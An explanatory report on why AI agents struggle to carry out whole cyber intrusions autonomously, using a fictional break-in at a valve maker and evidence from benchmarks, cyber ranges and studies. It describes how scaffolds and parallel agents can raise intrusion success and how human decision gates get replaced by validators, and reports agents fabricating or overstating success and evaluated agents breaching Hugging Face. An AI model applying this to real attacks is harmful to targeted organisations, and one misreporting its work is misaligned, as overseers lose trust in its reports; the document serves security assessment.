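# Bottlenecks in autonomous cyber intrusion

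## The stages of an intrusion and what counts as autonomous

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, followed by actions inside it towards a goal such as theft or sabotage. It is autonomous when an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries it out without a person directing the steps. For decades people did this work by hand, using conventional software to speed up the repetitive parts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of it when developers turn them into agents by giving them tools and letting them act in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and memory, divides up the task and sets the rules for when to continue.

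Agents do many individual steps of an intrusion well but have had more trouble completing whole intrusions. Four difficulties account for much of this gap: target validation, privilege escalation, access maintenance and human supervision. An invented example shows where each arises.

### A break-in at Tarn Valves

Tarn Valves is a fictional company that makes industrial valves at two sites and employs 300 people. A competitor pays a criminal group to steal the drawings of a valve that Tarn plans to launch in the autumn. The group's intrusion falls into stages that security specialists call tactics. The term comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The tactics have a usual order, but intruders often return to earlier ones.

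The group begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target. It searches public records and surveys internet-facing systems, and finds 60 machines that seem to belong to Tarn. Eleven of them belong to the company that bought Tarn's heating division some years ago and still runs servers under the old name. The survey also turns up two dozen apparent vulnerabilities, flaws in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. Most are false alarms because Tarn's technicians have already fixed them. Before going further, the group has to do target validation, which means confirming that a system is the intended one and that a claimed vulnerability on it is real.

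The next stage is the foothold, the first working access to a machine or account inside the target. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. At Tarn, the foothold is a valid account. A salesperson used the same password for work and for a shopping site, which leaked it. A password is a kind of credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a computer.

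The salesperson's account gives access to email and price lists but not to drawings. The group therefore needs privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than the foothold gave, on one machine or across the network. It also needs lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. The group alternates between the two. It moves from the salesperson's laptop to a shared server in the sales office, where it obtains the rights of the technician who looks after that server, and then uses those rights to open the engineering file server.

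The drawings turn out to be unfinished, and Tarn's engineers need another five weeks. Until then, the group has to keep its access usable through restarts, changed passwords and possible detection. This stage is called access maintenance, or persistence. Tarn restarts its machines every month to install updates, and an outside contractor watches the network for odd log-ins. The contractor is an active defender, meaning a person or program that responds to an intruder during the intrusion. When the drawings are ready, the group copies them out of the network, a step known as exfiltration.

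The group needs target validation for the servers of the sold division, for any password found in an old note, since it may have expired, and again in the last folder. An error at the beginning is the most serious, because the group would be breaking into a different company. The group must escalate privileges to get from the laptop to the file server, because the salesperson has no right to see the drawings. Access maintenance fills the five weeks, when the group makes no progress and could lose everything it has gained.

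Human supervision runs throughout an intrusion. One member of the group reads the results as they come in, judges whether a log-in at three in the morning is worth the risk, decides whether to stop after the contractor raises an alarm, and knows which drawing the client wants. If that person leaves, something else has to make those decisions.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much of the work a person has handed over is a matter of degree. Four degrees are enough to sort the known cases.

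| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do | At Tarn Valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions and drafts text or code | Everything that touches the network | The model explains what an unfamiliar server is probably for |
| Single tasks | Carries out one bounded task and returns the result | Choose the tasks, check the results, join them up | The model sorts the 60 machines by likely owner |
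| Execution with decision gates | Runs long stretches of the operation and stops at set points | Approve or refuse at each stop | The model works its way to the file server and waits for permission to open it |
| End-to-end autonomy | Carries the intrusion from a stated goal to its completion | State the goal | The group names the valve and receives the drawings |

A decision gate is a point where the operation waits for a person's approval. In early 2025, lower degrees of autonomy were expected. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes attackers who have a model write exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of a single vulnerability, and then chain the exploits together by hand. It forecast more such collaboration in the short term.

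By the end of that year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had disclosed a case at the third degree, a spying campaign it labelled GTG-1002. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for governments, cites Anthropic's estimate that the attackers automated 80–90% of the effort and kept people for critical decision points. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, says the operators kept control of targeting, verification and the key decisions.

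Such a percentage measures labour, which is a poor guide to the degree of autonomy. Suppose the group at Tarn automates 95% of its work but a member must still confirm that each server belongs to the right company. The operation pauses whenever that member sleeps, and it can attack only as many companies as the member can check. Conversely, an agent could do little work and still be autonomous end to end, if the target were easy and nobody had to approve anything.

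The degree of autonomy depends on the scaffold as well as the model. With different scaffolds, the same model can advise one attacker and run an operation for another. A developer can replace a gate, where the operation waits for a person, with a validator. The validator is a component, often itself a model, that judges whether a step has succeeded. The operation can then continue without waiting, but there is no longer a person who might notice that the validator is wrong.

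### Why worms are a different case

Programs have been breaking into computers without human direction for almost four decades. On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Without anyone directing it, the worm reached thousands of computers within a day, by common estimates about a tenth of those then on the internet.

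Morris had made the decisions in advance. His worm carried a short, fixed list of ways in: flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and the trust that some machines extended to others. If none of these worked on a machine, the worm couldn't get in. This hardly mattered, because a worm can fail against most of the machines it meets and still spread widely. The group at Tarn has only one target, so if the usual routes are closed, it has to find another route or give up.

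The worm also could not revise a bad rule. Morris had it install another copy one time in seven even where one seemed to be running already, in case administrators had faked a sign of infection. The worm kept following this rule as copies piled up and machines stalled. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread to computers in several other countries but did its damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. That was target validation of a sort, but its makers had worked out the arrangement beforehand and written it into the code.

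An agent, by contrast, has to work out much of this on arrival. Nobody outside Tarn knows that its sales server will lead to the engineering drawings, so nobody can tell the agent in advance. It has to guess from what it finds, test the guess and drop it if the test fails. Some malware already falls between the two kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions experimental programs that contact an AI service while they run to generate new code. Such programs depend on an outside provider, who can suspend the account, and as of early 2026 capable models were too large to pack inside the malware.

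### What the three kinds of test can show

Evidence about autonomy comes from narrow tasks, cyber ranges and live networks. Much of the disagreement over how far AI has progressed comes from treating one kind of result as if it were another.

A narrow task isolates one skill. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves success by recovering a hidden piece of text. These tests are easy to repeat and to use for comparing models over time. Irregular reports that top scores on Cybench, a public set of these exercises, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own unpublished hard tasks, the success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. The unpublished tasks are better evidence because the public ones may have been in the models' training data. However, Irregular changed scaffolds as well as models over the period, so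 some of the gain may come from the scaffolds.

Good results on one set of puzzles may not carry over even to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. The format is a deeper limit, because whoever sets a puzzle guarantees that an answer exists, and the solver usually learns at once whether an attempt was right. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, as TechInformed reports. DARPA could count them because it knew where they were. At Tarn nobody knows the answers in advance, so a narrow task leaves out most of target validation.

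A cyber range is a simulated network built for testing attacks. It can show whether an agent links the steps of an intrusion, keeps track of what it has found and recovers from dead ends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, divided its Zero Energy range into separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, and did not deliberately build in an attack route through them. It told the models only their objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the objective in every completed run.

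The conditions of the test decide how much of that carries over to a company like Tarn:

- Software on the machines blocked some hostile activity automatically, but there was no security operations centre, the team that watches a network and investigates alarms, and no person or AI system responded to the intruder.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation. That plausibly made privilege escalation easier.
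- An error in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines, so part of the foothold stage fell away.
- The run ended when the model recovered one administrator's credential. It did not have to steal anything or stay hidden for weeks, and the typical run took less than two days.
- The network was small, with no real users, no cloud identity services and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a working company.

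Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence about privilege escalation and weak evidence about access maintenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes similar caution from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. He said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Help Net Security also reports his view that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own.

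Live networks have the users, clutter and defenders that a cyber range lacks. Some of the evidence from them comes from tests that the owner has agreed to. XBOW, a company that builds an AI agent for such tests, reports that its agent reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The agent was working on real systems, but finding and reporting a flaw is only one step of an intrusion. A test that went further would put a working business at risk, so the testers would normally set limits and keep someone ready to stop it. This would reintroduce human supervision, when the testers want to study how the agent acts without it.

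The rest of the live evidence comes from incidents rather than designed experiments. Investigators mainly see attacks that somebody noticed, and they often cannot tell which actions were taken by the AI system and which by a person. The NCSC has observed a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors since September 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers used agent software made for authorised testing against internet-facing services, and in some cases they breached systems. None of the vulnerabilities was new. The agency described faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks by malicious people with AI tools, but this description does not show how closely those people directed the tools.

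### The judgement of February 2026

The most widely backed assessment of the state of autonomous intrusion is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. More than 100 experts contributed, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to the report's Office of the Chair in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (3 February 2026).

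The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that nobody had yet reported a real attack that a general-purpose AI system ran from end to end. Such an attack could still have gone undetected or undisclosed. The report attributed the lack of reported cases to these systems' inability to carry out long, multi-stage sequences reliably. It cited research in which systems executed irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and could not recover from simple errors without human help.

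Any one of these would be enough to spoil the operation at Tarn. An agent on the sales server might start examining the printers, which have nothing to do with the drawings. It might forget that the technician's password has already failed on one machine, try it there again and set off the contractor's alarm. Or it might mistype a folder name, get an error message and abandon the file server it had spent two days reaching. Even an agent skilled at hacking could make these mistakes. Irregular reached much the same conclusion in late 2025. It found that models were competent at the next move but unreliable at planning over thousands of moves, though the newest ones were beginning to recover from simple dead ends.

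The judgement has since become dated. In September 2026 a different body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a brief on the summer's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 experts and is co-chaired by Bengio. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio stressed that the breach had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February statement about the public record should therefore be read as covering only the period up to that month. Its claim about long sequences drew on models from 2025 and earlier, and the Zero Energy runs count against it, at least for a simulated network with no security team.

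## Why a whole intrusion is harder to automate than its steps

An agent can be good at every step of an intrusion and still fail at most intrusions, because a single failed step can end the attempt. The chance of failure depends on how many steps there are, how often each one succeeds, and whether the agent notices when one has gone wrong.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If an intrusion has *n* necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. One simulated attack that AISI uses in its tests has 32 steps. A chain of that length succeeds 19% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, 52% at 98% per step, and 72% at 99%. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% per step will look only slightly better in a test of single skills, but it will complete almost four times as many intrusions.

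This leaves out second chances. Let *d* be the probability that the agent notices a failed step, and suppose that it then tries once more with the same chance of success. The success rate of the step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. The added term is the chance that the first try fails, times the chance that the agent notices, times the chance that the second try works. For an agent that gets 90% of steps right the first time, the results are:

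| Share of failures the agent notices (*d*) | Success rate of a step, with one retry | Success rate of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% |
| Half | 94.5% | 16% |
| Four in five | 97.2% | 40% |
| All | 99% | 72% |

The agent in the last row is no more skilled at any single task than the agent in the first. The only difference is that it can tell when it has failed. At Tarn Valves, a password rejected by the file server is easy to recover from, because the agent gets an error message and can look for another password. A copying job that stops halfway without an error is more serious, because the agent leaves with half the drawings and believes it has finished. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which studied agents in three fields of ordinary work, likewise attributes failure on long tasks more to errors the agent cannot see, and so cannot undo,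 than to the number of errors.

Checking every step can also introduce errors, however. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) extends the formula to cover a checker that sometimes flags a correct step, which the agent may then spoil by trying to fix it. If an agent gets 95% of steps right, and a checker catches 80% of its errors, of which the agent repairs 90%, checking rescues 3.6 steps in every hundred. But if the checker also flags 10% of the correct steps, and the agent spoils 40% of those, it loses 3.8 steps in every hundred and would do better without the checker.

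Such false alarms arise easily when an action takes effect but the agent receives a timeout or an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents then repeat the action and create duplicates, and that checking the system's real state before retrying helps. On Tarn's network, the duplicate might be a second odd log-in that the contractor could notice.

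### The formula against a test result

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If all the steps were equally hard, three completions in ten would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step. An agent that had this success rate and stopped at its first failure would complete about 18 steps on average. The gap is wider for the seven unfinished attempts, which must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with about 12 under the same assumptions.

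Differences in difficulty between steps would explain this. A hard step lowers the completion rate by the same amount wherever it falls, but the agent gets further before it stalls if the hard steps come late. The agent could also retry after a failure, so the 96.3% is the success rate for a step after all its retries. To reach that rate with one retry for each failure it noticed, an agent would need to get 81% of steps right the first time if it noticed every failure, and 93% if it noticed half.

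The formula is also inaccurate when several steps can fail for the same reason. If an agent wrongly decides early on that an account has administrator's rights, that mistake can make a dozen later steps fail. Failures are then concentrated in some of the attempts. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in half of all attempts and 91% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95%, but 39% of chains succeed instead of 19%. Retries help little in the worse half, though, because each one starts from the same mistake.

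Some attempts may simply have run out of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found the same for three of the five models it compared on this attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off by that limit, at a higher score. The Decoder reports that this version finished six of ten attempts, which implies a success rate of 98.4% per step.

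Finally, ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, and so with per-step success rates from 92% to nearly 99%. Even the gap between 18 steps and 22 could be due to chance.

Larger data sets exist for software work. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be completed by the model at a stated success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a skilled human. This is *p*ⁿ in another form, and it predicts that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third as long as the horizon for 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between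 a sixth and a quarter as long.

That pattern would fit a risk that falls as a task goes on, and Ord has since replaced his constant rate with a falling one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which quotes his change of mind, argues that the data cannot show this either. If tasks differ in difficulty, agents fail the hard ones early, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy. The average risk then seems to fall even if it is constant within each task. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

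Other measurements suggest that the risk of error rises during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% the formula predicted. But the ten models in that study averaged 50.5% on long tasks, well above the 34% the formula predicts from their average score on short tasks.

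*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. In the work it covers, runs tended either to go well or to derail completely. This assumption therefore helps explain why long chains are hard, but it is a poor guide to how often a particular agent will complete a particular intrusion.

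### How often agents notice a failure

Testers can measure *d* more easily in ordinary office tasks, where they can break something on purpose and know the right answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, did this with four agents in 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs still ended with the right answer, and 6% to 26% ended in a fabrication, a wrong answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the agent. When a tool denied permission, 78% of runs ended in an honest report of failure and 15% in a fabrication. When a tool returned partial data as if it were complete, 38% ended in a fabrication.

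Several of these agents ran on old or small models, so the best current ones probably do better. But DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still fabricated in 27% of the runs with partial data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that the fabrication rate depended almost entirely on whether the failure was stated in the tool's response, and that agents told of a failure reported it honestly. An attacker can make their own tools report errors clearly but has no such influence over the responses from Tarn's servers.

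The obvious remedy for false claims of success is an independent check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service agents whose results could be checked against a database. The agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they had failed and 47% of the retail tasks. In telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this large gap.

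However, AI judges that only read the record of the agent's actions were little help. Advani tried five models as judges with five kinds of instruction, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message. An attacker who replaces a decision gate with an AI validator may therefore gain less than the table above suggests, unless the validator can test the result directly.

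### Lost plans and forgotten passwords

The formula treats a long chain as more of the same steps. Studies of penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, suggest that longer chains also fail in different ways. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read the logs of 200 failed attempts by five agents. In 42% of them the agent lacked a tool or piece of knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58% it had what it needed and lost its way:

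- In 18% of the failures, it forgot something it had found, such as a password, before the point where it needed it.
- In 16%, it committed too early to one route and missed an easier one.
- In 12%, it kept gathering information and never acted on it.
- In another 12%, it completed individual stages but could not join them together.

On web puzzles that took one to three steps, 68% of the agents' failures came from problems with tools and knowledge. On a practice network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% came from problems with planning and memory. Testing the agents only on short tasks would mostly have revealed the problems that better tools can fix.

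Two other studies describe similar behaviour. In *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), agents repeated commands they had already completed. In *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), an agent sometimes declared a stage finished when it had only worked out how to do it. The second paper introduces a scaffold that keeps a structured record of the operation. With it, such failures became much rarer, and the rest were mostly on expert-level tasks that combined several vulnerabilities.

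Deng and colleagues think weak planning will persist however good the models become. But their five agents ran on models no newer than 2025. Mythos Preview has since completed 32 steps, so at least part of the weakness seems to have come from the models.

### Where agents stalled in the Canadian study

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed examination of such failures inside a network. Canada's National Research Council, working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ran agents in a cyber range and looked for the point where each stopped making progress.

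The system has three parts. An orchestrator plans the operation and tracks it. An executor runs the commands and returns the output. A validator compares the output with the criterion for success and decides whether to continue, retry, submit the result or stop. The same AI model served as orchestrator and validator in each run, so the validator could have the same blind spots as the orchestrator.

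The researchers wrote two scenarios, both about lateral movement. In the first, the agent starts with few rights on an ordinary workstation where an administrator is logged in. Nine subtasks lead from there to a protected resource. In the second, the agent starts with administrator's rights on a jump server, a machine that staff pass through to reach others. Ten subtasks lead through another workstation to a domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network, and then to a restricted file. Both scenarios end with the agent removing its traces.

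Agents attempted each scenario in three modes. In the expert-defined mode, a specialist who had solved the scenario by hand supplied the subtasks and success criteria. In the self-scaffolded mode, the agent received a broad objective and wrote its own subtasks. In the fully autonomous mode, the agent had only the objective and what it could observe from its foothold, and had to do its own reconnaissance.

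The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, none newer than late 2025. For each combination of model, scenario and mode, the researchers kept only the run that got furthest. A panel of five newer AI models then read the complete log of that run, and each named the main reason progress had stopped. The 29 complete panels gave 145 judgements. Another panel was incomplete because a provider's cybersecurity filter blocked a judge.

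Even in these best runs, no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in the second scenario's expert-defined mode. Judging by the order in which Lohrasbi and colleagues list the steps, no agent retrieved the restricted file, even though an expert had told the agents what to do and in what order.

The reasons agents stalled varied with the scenario and with whether they followed an expert's plan or wrote their own. In the first scenario, agents with an expert's plan mostly struggled to carry it out, and the most common complaint was badly constructed commands. When agents wrote their own plans, the judges blamed planning for the stalls of all four models that the study compares most closely. The agents had made unchecked assumptions or skipped something that a later step depended on. In the second scenario, the main problems were planning and recovery when agents had the expert's plan,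 and execution when they wrote their own.

The judges also recorded whether an agent had adapted meaningfully to failure. Rewording a command or switching tools did not count if the agent kept the assumption that had failed. In a recurring example, an agent had the password for one account, assumed it would work for a different account, and tried it with one tool after another. The table gives the number of judgements of no meaningful adaptation for the same four models.

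| Mode | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-defined | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Self-scaffolded | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fully autonomous | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

Agents could adapt, but rarely did. In the first scenario's self-scaffolded mode, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on a method of extracting credentials, switched to guessing passwords, and reached the objective. In the second scenario, an expert's plan did not help agents adapt. When agents got a second try, they often repeated the first. The retry formula assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the original attempt, but a retry may have almost no chance of working when a wrong belief caused the failure.

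Validators were more prone to overstate their case when they said that a step had worked than when they said it had failed. In a separate assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the caution of the explanations that validators gave for their verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations scored 0.70 in 19 runs with verdicts of success and 0.92 in 18 runs with verdicts of failure. Some validators had accepted the creation of a file as proof that a program was running. Overconfidence does the most harm when the verdict is success, because the operation then moves on. Nobody measured how often the verdicts were wrong, so the 0.70, which rates only the explanations, cannot be used as a value for *d*.

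The study is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. Keeping only the best runs makes the three unreached subtasks more significant, but it also means the counts are not failure rates. The 20 judgements in a cell of the table come from four runs. All the judges were AI models, with no human labels to check them against. In 11 of the 23 panels for the four main models, fewer than four of the five judges agreed on the cause. The study covered only two scenarios in one environment, with no active defender. A defended network would presumably have been harder, while current models would probably get further.

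### Many fresh agents in parallel

XBOW, whose testing agent topped the HackerOne leaderboard, disputes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s claim that AI systems cannot reliably carry out long attack sequences. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (March 2026), XBOW researcher Albert Ziegler argues that the claim describes a single general-purpose agent working alone. XBOW's system uses thousands of short-lived agents, each with a narrow task and no memory of earlier mistakes. A permanent coordinator assigns the tasks, and conventional software, not an AI model, checks whether each finding is real. If one agent reaches a dead end at step 4 of 20, another starts afresh and may find a different route.

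Repeated tries can make up for a low success rate. If one try succeeds 30% of the time, ten independent tries produce at least one success 97% of the time. AISI's test is a small example, since Mythos Preview failed seven times and still completed the attack. Ziegler describes a 48-step chain that XBOW's system carried out on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it up and correcting errors locally. These two cases are evidence against the claim that length alone makes agents fail.

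XBOW sells automated testing and produced these figures itself, but Ziegler acknowledges that the comparison is limited. He says XBOW works within an agreed scope and does not continue attacks through to lateral movement, persistence and data theft. Within that scope, many findings have a clear test, which brings *d* close to 1. It is harder to write a test for whether the folder on Tarn's server holds the final drawings or last year's draft.

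The 97% also depends on the tries being independent. Suppose the 30% is an average over many companies, half of which the agent breaks into 50% of the time and half 10% of the time. With ten tries at each company, it would break into 83% of them. If the agent always succeeds at three companies in ten and never at the other seven, ten tries would still get it into only 30%. Fresh agents built on the same model are likely to have the same weaknesses, so a network that stops one may stop them all.

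Each extra try also uses as many resources as the first. McFadyen and colleagues compared dividing a fixed budget among ten tries with using it all on one long try. They tested three sets of software and mathematics tasks, not cyber tasks, but each action in these tasks changes what the agent faces next, as it does in an intrusion. Dividing the budget raised the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Newer models gained less than older ones, and a few did worse than with one long try.

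A fresh agent has no memory of earlier errors, but it needs a record of what has already been done, and that record can be wrong. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had models take over half-finished tasks in everyday apps after a change to the data had failed to take effect. The new agents completed 45% of the tasks when the record correctly listed the change as failed, and 28% when it wrongly listed the change as successful. XBOW's separate validation should keep some false entries out of the record, but only where a test exists.

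The strongest reply to XBOW is that on a monitored network, a failed attempt can spoil the next one. This did not happen in AISI's simulated company, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but it could happen at Tarn. Suppose each try there has a 30% chance of success, a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that leads the contractor to shut the intruders out, and a 50% chance of failing quietly. If the group makes up to ten tries, one after another, its chance of success is about 60%, and further tries hardly raise it. Running all ten at once would not avoid the problem, because the agents would share the salesperson's account and the contractor could lock them all out by changing one password.

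## Target validation: finding the right system and checking that findings are real

Unlike a locked account, many mistakes about a target give no clear sign that something has gone wrong. An agent could spend a week on a server that belongs to the buyer of Tarn Valves' old heating division, with every command working as intended, and not find the drawings because they were never there.

To validate a target, an intruder has to decide which system is worth attacking, confirm that a system is the intended one, and check that each claimed flaw, credential or foothold is real. These tasks need different kinds of evidence, so an agent can be good at one and bad at another.

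| Question | What settles it | What an agent may accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is worth attacking? | Nothing in advance; only later does it become clear whether the system led to the drawings | The first weakness it finds, or the starting point in its instructions |
| Is this the intended system? | A source outside the system, such as ownership records or a list from the client | A matching name, or the fact that the system is within reach |
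| Is the finding real? | An effect that could not occur if the finding were false, such as opening a file that only that account can open | A scanner's warning, or a normal-looking reply from a server |

The way agents work probably makes them more likely to accept the weaker evidence. A language model takes in the operator's instructions, its own earlier guesses and a server's replies as one stream of text. Unless the scaffold records which statements somebody has checked, the model can later treat a guess as fact. The task also favours concluding that the server is Tarn's, because the agent can then carry on instead of starting again.

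### Choosing where to look

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz's research team, measured how much worse agents perform when they have to choose their own target. Irregular and Wiz built ten practice websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real one, such as an exposed database. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, an agent was supposed to exploit the flaw to reach a hidden flag. A professional tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. The agents ran on three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

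When the testers pointed agents at one site at a time, all three models solved the same nine sites. Counting failed attempts, each success cost less than $1 on six sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. The testers then asked agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted the sites. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and were less likely to follow a promising lead to the end. The human tester, by contrast, had narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

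The sites were the same in both versions and a flag still confirmed each success, so most of the loss must come from having to choose among sites. Choosing would probably be harder on a real network, because every site on this domain had a flaw worth finding. A run on the harder sites cost about $2. If only one site in fifty had a usable flaw, even an agent that never missed one would spend about $100 per success. That is still little compared with the rewards of $2,000 to $27,500 that Wiz and Irregular list for most of these flaws. An attacker could therefore afford poor choices, but they also take time, and at Tarn each extra attempt could set off the contractor's alarm.

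A misleading starting point can hinder an agent more than a broad scope. Wiz had detected odd activity on a customer's cloud server, and investigators wanted to know how an intruder had got in. They gave an agent three folders found in an initial search of the server. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed with those folders and found nothing. A human investigator then searched far more widely and, in about five minutes, found an exposed management page that still accepted its default password. The human had the advantage of having watched the agent fail, but the agent had been free to widen its search too. Agents also searched too narrowly on the one practice site that no model solved. They kept attacking the site directly, but the way in was a credential that had leaked into public code.

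In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) observed agents choosing badly on a live network. The Stanford-led team had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. All of them started with a student's account. One of the two versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, came second overall. But ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness as soon as it found one and move on. On one remote-control device, it reported minor misconfigurations but missed a flaw that eight of the ten professionals found and that allowed an intruder to take over a Windows machine. ARTEMIS missed it partly because it could not use graphical interfaces.

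Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each one at least once, which suggests that it had the skill to carry out the attacks but hadn't known where to look. When the hints were vague, it often submitted several minor findings and still missed the intended flaw.

Agents can compensate for choosing targets poorly by trying more of them, at least until someone notices the attack. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at a time, so it could follow several leads at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. The version that ran only on GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour.

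All these results come from 2025 models. The two newer OpenAI models that completed AISI's Zero Energy range in 2026 were given only an objective, so they evidently chose a workable route through a small network, but neither had to decide which of many organisations was worth attacking.

### Telling real findings from false ones

The university trial also shows how often agents report findings that are not real. The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to check what the participants submitted, with these results:

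| Participant | Reports | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 97% |

The researchers tested the existing scaffolds CyAgent and Codex for comparison. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports, and the other two submitted one each. About a third of the agents' 41 reports were false.

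ARTEMIS mistakenly reported that it had logged in with default passwords after the server returned the standard code for a successful request. The log-in had failed, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the log-in page, which loaded successfully. Anyone looking at a screen would have seen the empty form again. ARTEMIS could have checked whether it was logged in by trying to open a page that only a logged-in user can see.

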